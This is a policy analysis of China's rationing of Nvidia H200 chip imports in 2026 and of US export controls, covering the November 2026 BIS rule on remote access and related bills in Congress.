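Inference on domestic chips is going better. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" is vague, and the statement was not about training. Still, a leading Chinese lab was using domestic chips to serve real users, as Beijing wanted.

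The high price of the H200 suggests that many Chinese buyers would still choose it if they could get it. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's shortage of computing power in the near term. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the market, but domestic chips can dominate sales in a market that keeps most foreign chips out.

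### Why Beijing held back

The best evidence of Beijing's motives is what it let in and what it kept out.

Protecting demand for domestic chips best explains the rationing. A chipmaker needs large orders to pay for new factories and better designs, and customers who use its chips every day help improve the software. If Alibaba and ByteDance could buy all the H200s they wanted, Huawei would lose many of those orders. The July plan limits that loss by allowing Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserving inference for domestic suppliers as far as possible. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post called it a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

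A large order for another Nvidia product does not fit this account as well. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to AsiaOne. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export rules. The combined list price was over $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card. At $27,000 each, the whole July allowance of H200s would cost at most $5.4 billion, less than a sixth as much.

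Graphics cards like these usually lack the fast links between chips that large training runs depend on, so the companies probably want them mostly for inference. Beijing had told them to use Chinese chips for that work. If officials let the cards in, they are limiting self-reliance, presumably because domestic suppliers cannot meet demand. But Reuters reported orders, not deliveries, and the Chinese internet regulator could still block the card, as it did the RTX Pro 6000D. The companies may have ordered so many because they feared a ban.

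The Information attributed the January pause to fear of stockpiling. That fear also fits the later rules, since a company that has to justify each purchase cannot easily buy three years' supply at once, and it helps explain why ByteDance and Tencent got only 10,000 chips each. It does not explain why the first sizeable deliveries came only in the summer, since officials could have approved small batches in February.

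Beijing has also cited cybersecurity, and had raised security concerns about the H20 a year before. The policy partly fits this explanation, because an inference system handles users' questions and documents, while a company can train a model on machines kept off the public internet. Bloomberg reported in January that officials meant to exclude the military and critical infrastructure, which also fits a security motive. But ByteDance and Tencent hold data on hundreds of millions of people, and a government that believed the H200 contained a serious back door would be unlikely to let them install 10,000 each. Security may therefore be a real concern but not the main reason for the limits.

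The weakest explanation is that Beijing was bargaining with Washington. Withholding approval did give China something to offer, since the United States collects 25% on the chips and Nvidia wants the sales, and an unwritten policy is easy to give up in a deal. But no report on the July plan mentions an American concession in return, and The Information's sources attributed the change to demand for computing power. When reporters asked about the plan, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues.

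The bargaining theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters could read tighter curbs as pressure and looser ones as a goodwill gesture. A change in import approvals soon after a specific American offer would be better evidence. Nvidia's halt in November does not help, because Kress did not say whether Beijing, Washington or the company itself made the decision.

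## What the episode meant for US export controls

The Trump administration approved H200 exports to China expecting Chinese companies to buy the chips in large numbers. Supporters thought the sales would weaken Huawei, and opponents thought they would speed up Chinese AI. Beijing let in too few chips to test either prediction fully, but its behaviour counts against parts of both.

### The case for selling

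David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the central argument for selling chips to China in July 2025, when the administration reopened sales of the weaker H20. He said the United States was not selling China its best chips but could "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

Supporters also hoped to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, because the more code a company has written for it, the harder it is to switch.

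The sales would also bring in money for research. Jensen Huang put the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence analysts thought the H200 alone could earn $10 billion a year there, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. This argument has weakened as Nvidia has grown. At the latest quarterly rate, its data-centre business takes in about $430 billion a year, so $10 billion would add little more than 2%.

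US officials thought they were conceding little by allowing H200 sales to China. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, and they judged that Huawei already offered comparable systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of weaker processors. But Huawei could not make nearly enough of those processors to meet Chinese demand.

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that the plan might already have failed. "They're rejecting our chips," he said. Washington had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips, but he thought the Chinese government had "figured that out". He was relying on a news article. The next day he identified it as a Financial Times report that China would limit access through an approval process (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Limiting access falls short of rejecting the chips, and Beijing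 had not yet publicly accepted or refused the H200. His description of China's motive has proved more accurate, since protecting demand for domestic chips best explains the rationing that followed.

### The case against

Opponents start from the claim that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek also delayed a model after technical trouble training it on Chinese chips, and the H200 is well suited to training.

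They also doubt that the sales would hurt Huawei. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry, which could make up for a lot of lost orders. And if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales do not reduce Huawei's revenue.

Janet Egan's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (CNAS, 2025) concluded that chip sales were unlikely to create lasting dependence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* recommended denying China all AI chips. It called the January licensing rule incoherent because strict enforcement of the conditions would probably block most exports, while loose enforcement would leave the security risks in place.

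### How much computing power was at stake

The January rule capped exports of each chip at half of what its maker had shipped for use in the United States. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so analysts had to estimate the cap.

| | H200 sales assumed | H200s allowed | Added computing power compared with China's own 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2 million worldwide, 85% American | 850,000 | A little over 2 times |
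| Institute for Progress | About 2.1 million worldwide, 75% American | 787,500, perhaps up to 1 million | About 4 times |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million in the United States | About 1 million | 2.5 times |

The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate seems high, because its figure for American sales matches the one CNAS uses for the whole world. The comparisons with Chinese production vary more. CNAS averaged two forecasts for 2026, one of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips and the other of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D, and converted the result to about 390,000 H200s by total processing performance. The ratio in the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) implies only about 250,000. CNAS warns that Chinese output could be much higher if China solves its memory shortage, which would make the H200s matter less.

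Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s, so without China's curbs they would probably have reached the cap. The cap would not have risen much afterwards, because American customers had mostly moved to newer chips.

The rule's protection for American supply might have stopped sales sooner. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would take chips from American customers, but strong evidence that making more H200s would. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s. The lost B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s:

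(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

This is the maximum loss, because it assumes memory makers cannot raise output at all. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then reportedly paused in March while it waited for Beijing and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips. Huang said later that month that H200 production was restarting. China's hesitation probably helped American buyers for at least a few weeks.

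Nvidia had sold at most about 122,000 chips to China by late October, around 14% of CNAS's ceiling. That was nearly a third of CNAS's estimate of China's own output for the year, so even the rationed supply added meaningfully to China's total.

Opponents also worried about the precedent. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that applying the same 50% formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. That would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000%. Supporters of the H200 deal can reply that the administration had refused to sell Blackwell chips. CNAS, which opposed the deal, acknowledged that America's lead would widen if its own computing power kept tripling each year while exports to China stayed fixed.

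### Testing the arguments against Beijing's behaviour

Beijing's refusal shows that a government can prevent dependence on US chips by keeping them out. Chinese companies' orders suggest that they would not have switched to Huawei if they could have bought H200s freely. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026), wrote that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives". The plan to disadvantage China depended on Beijing allowing the sales, but if Chinese officials agreed with Triolo and Sacks about their effect, they had a reason to block them.

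Supporters of sales can answer that Washington provoked China's refusal by cutting off the H20 after Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of them, then reversing the decision within months. Brookings argues that this taught Chinese officials not to rely on chips that the United States could cut off again. In December 2025, Nvidia made a related complaint that three years of "overbroad export controls" had helped its foreign competitors.

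But Brookings also describes an earlier case that weakens this reply. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, even though their networks were better, until its own UnionPay could compete. No American export control prompted that decision, and Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment in China until 2024. A steadier chip policy might have kept Nvidia in China for longer, but Beijing would probably still have favoured a domestic supplier once it had a usable one.

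The July 2026 plan to ration H200s mainly for training is harder for supporters to explain. It let China relieve its worst shortage while Huawei lost few orders, much as opponents had predicted. Supporters can fairly point out that Nvidia's software matters most for training code, so even a small supply keeps some of China's best engineers using it. But those engineers' companies must also learn to run their models on Huawei's chips, which should make a later switch away from Nvidia easier.

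American licence conditions may have slowed the first H200 sales, but after Washington reportedly cleared ten buyers in May, the main limit was China's own approval process. The low deliveries therefore do not vindicate US export controls.

Better evidence for the controls comes from products the United States still withholds, including Blackwell chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even Brookings, which opposes tighter controls, attributes Chinese AI models' months-long lag to a shortage of computing power. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief argues that the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development" despite smuggling.

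Beijing's choice is awkward for this side too. If computing power were China's main concern, officials would be unlikely to have turned away several hundred thousand chips. Brookings suggests that they accept weaker models now in order to build a stronger chip industry later, and that they care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. The companies that compete on models may well disagree. Export controls can therefore hold back Chinese AI companies without putting much pressure on the government to change course.

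Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October, close to the annual rate that Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast. Brookings was therefore premature in writing in June that the United States was out of the Chinese AI chip market for good, though its judgement has looked better since Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time at a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, sending its code and data over the internet, and downloading the finished model. The chips can be Blackwells, which are better than any the H200 policy allowed into China.

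For years, American export rules allowed companies to provide computing power through the cloud. BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover this and reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Chinese companies had less freedom to own chips abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a sale to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence, wherever that company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). American rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China. But a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent could still buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance or Alibaba.

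Brookings cites several reports of such rentals but considers their scale marginal. US officials took them more seriously, partly because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

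### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, which takes effect before the public has commented. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late on Megaspeed.

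The main test is where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, covers customers based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The licence requirements work as follows:

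- **New chips:** anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give such customers significant computing power.
- **A change of use:** if a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a licence.
- **Existing services:** a data centre that was already providing this much computing power has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it risks future export restrictions.

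"Significant" means more than 12 million in combined total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In chips, that is:

- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

The threshold is low compared with the largest AI data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips. It also applies across linked data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large job among several sites.

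Under the rule, BIS will review licence applications for the rentals case by case rather than ban them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users. ByteDance could still rent foreign chips to pick videos for TikTok, but a data centre would need a licence to rent it 1,000 H200s for training a language model.

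A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

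Some press accounts got important details of the rule wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the main restrictions apply to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but they apply wherever the data centre is. He also writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences, whereas the rule gives that period to data centres already serving the covered customers. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

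The rule could make Beijing's import limits harder for China to bear. Chinese companies that could not get H200s at home had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad, but many of those arrangements now need American permission. If Beijing responds by admitting more H200s, that would suggest the rentals had softened the effects of rationing. Brookings had warned in June that extending controls to third countries would mainly isolate American companies, and buyers in the five added countries may consider Chinese chips if licences are slow.

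### Where Congress stands

Members of Congress have responded with bills to restrict chip sales and close gaps in enforcement. The GAIN AI Act, which did not become law, aimed to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the supply certification in the January H200 rule borrows heavily from it. The Institute for Progress describes a later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, as part of the same effort to put American buyers first.

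In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills. The Chip Security Act, which was also moving through Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). CNAS supports location checks and notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed the technology for them. Chatham House expects export controls alone to largely fail because they focus on hardware, and AI progress now depends on more than hardware.

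The House has also passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. In mid-November the Associated Press reported that senators were seeking further measures, including congressional review of licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and a requirement that the Commerce Department track chips. Another proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

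John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule does much of what Lawler wants to do by law, but a later administration could undo a regulation more easily than a law. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued less than two years earlier.
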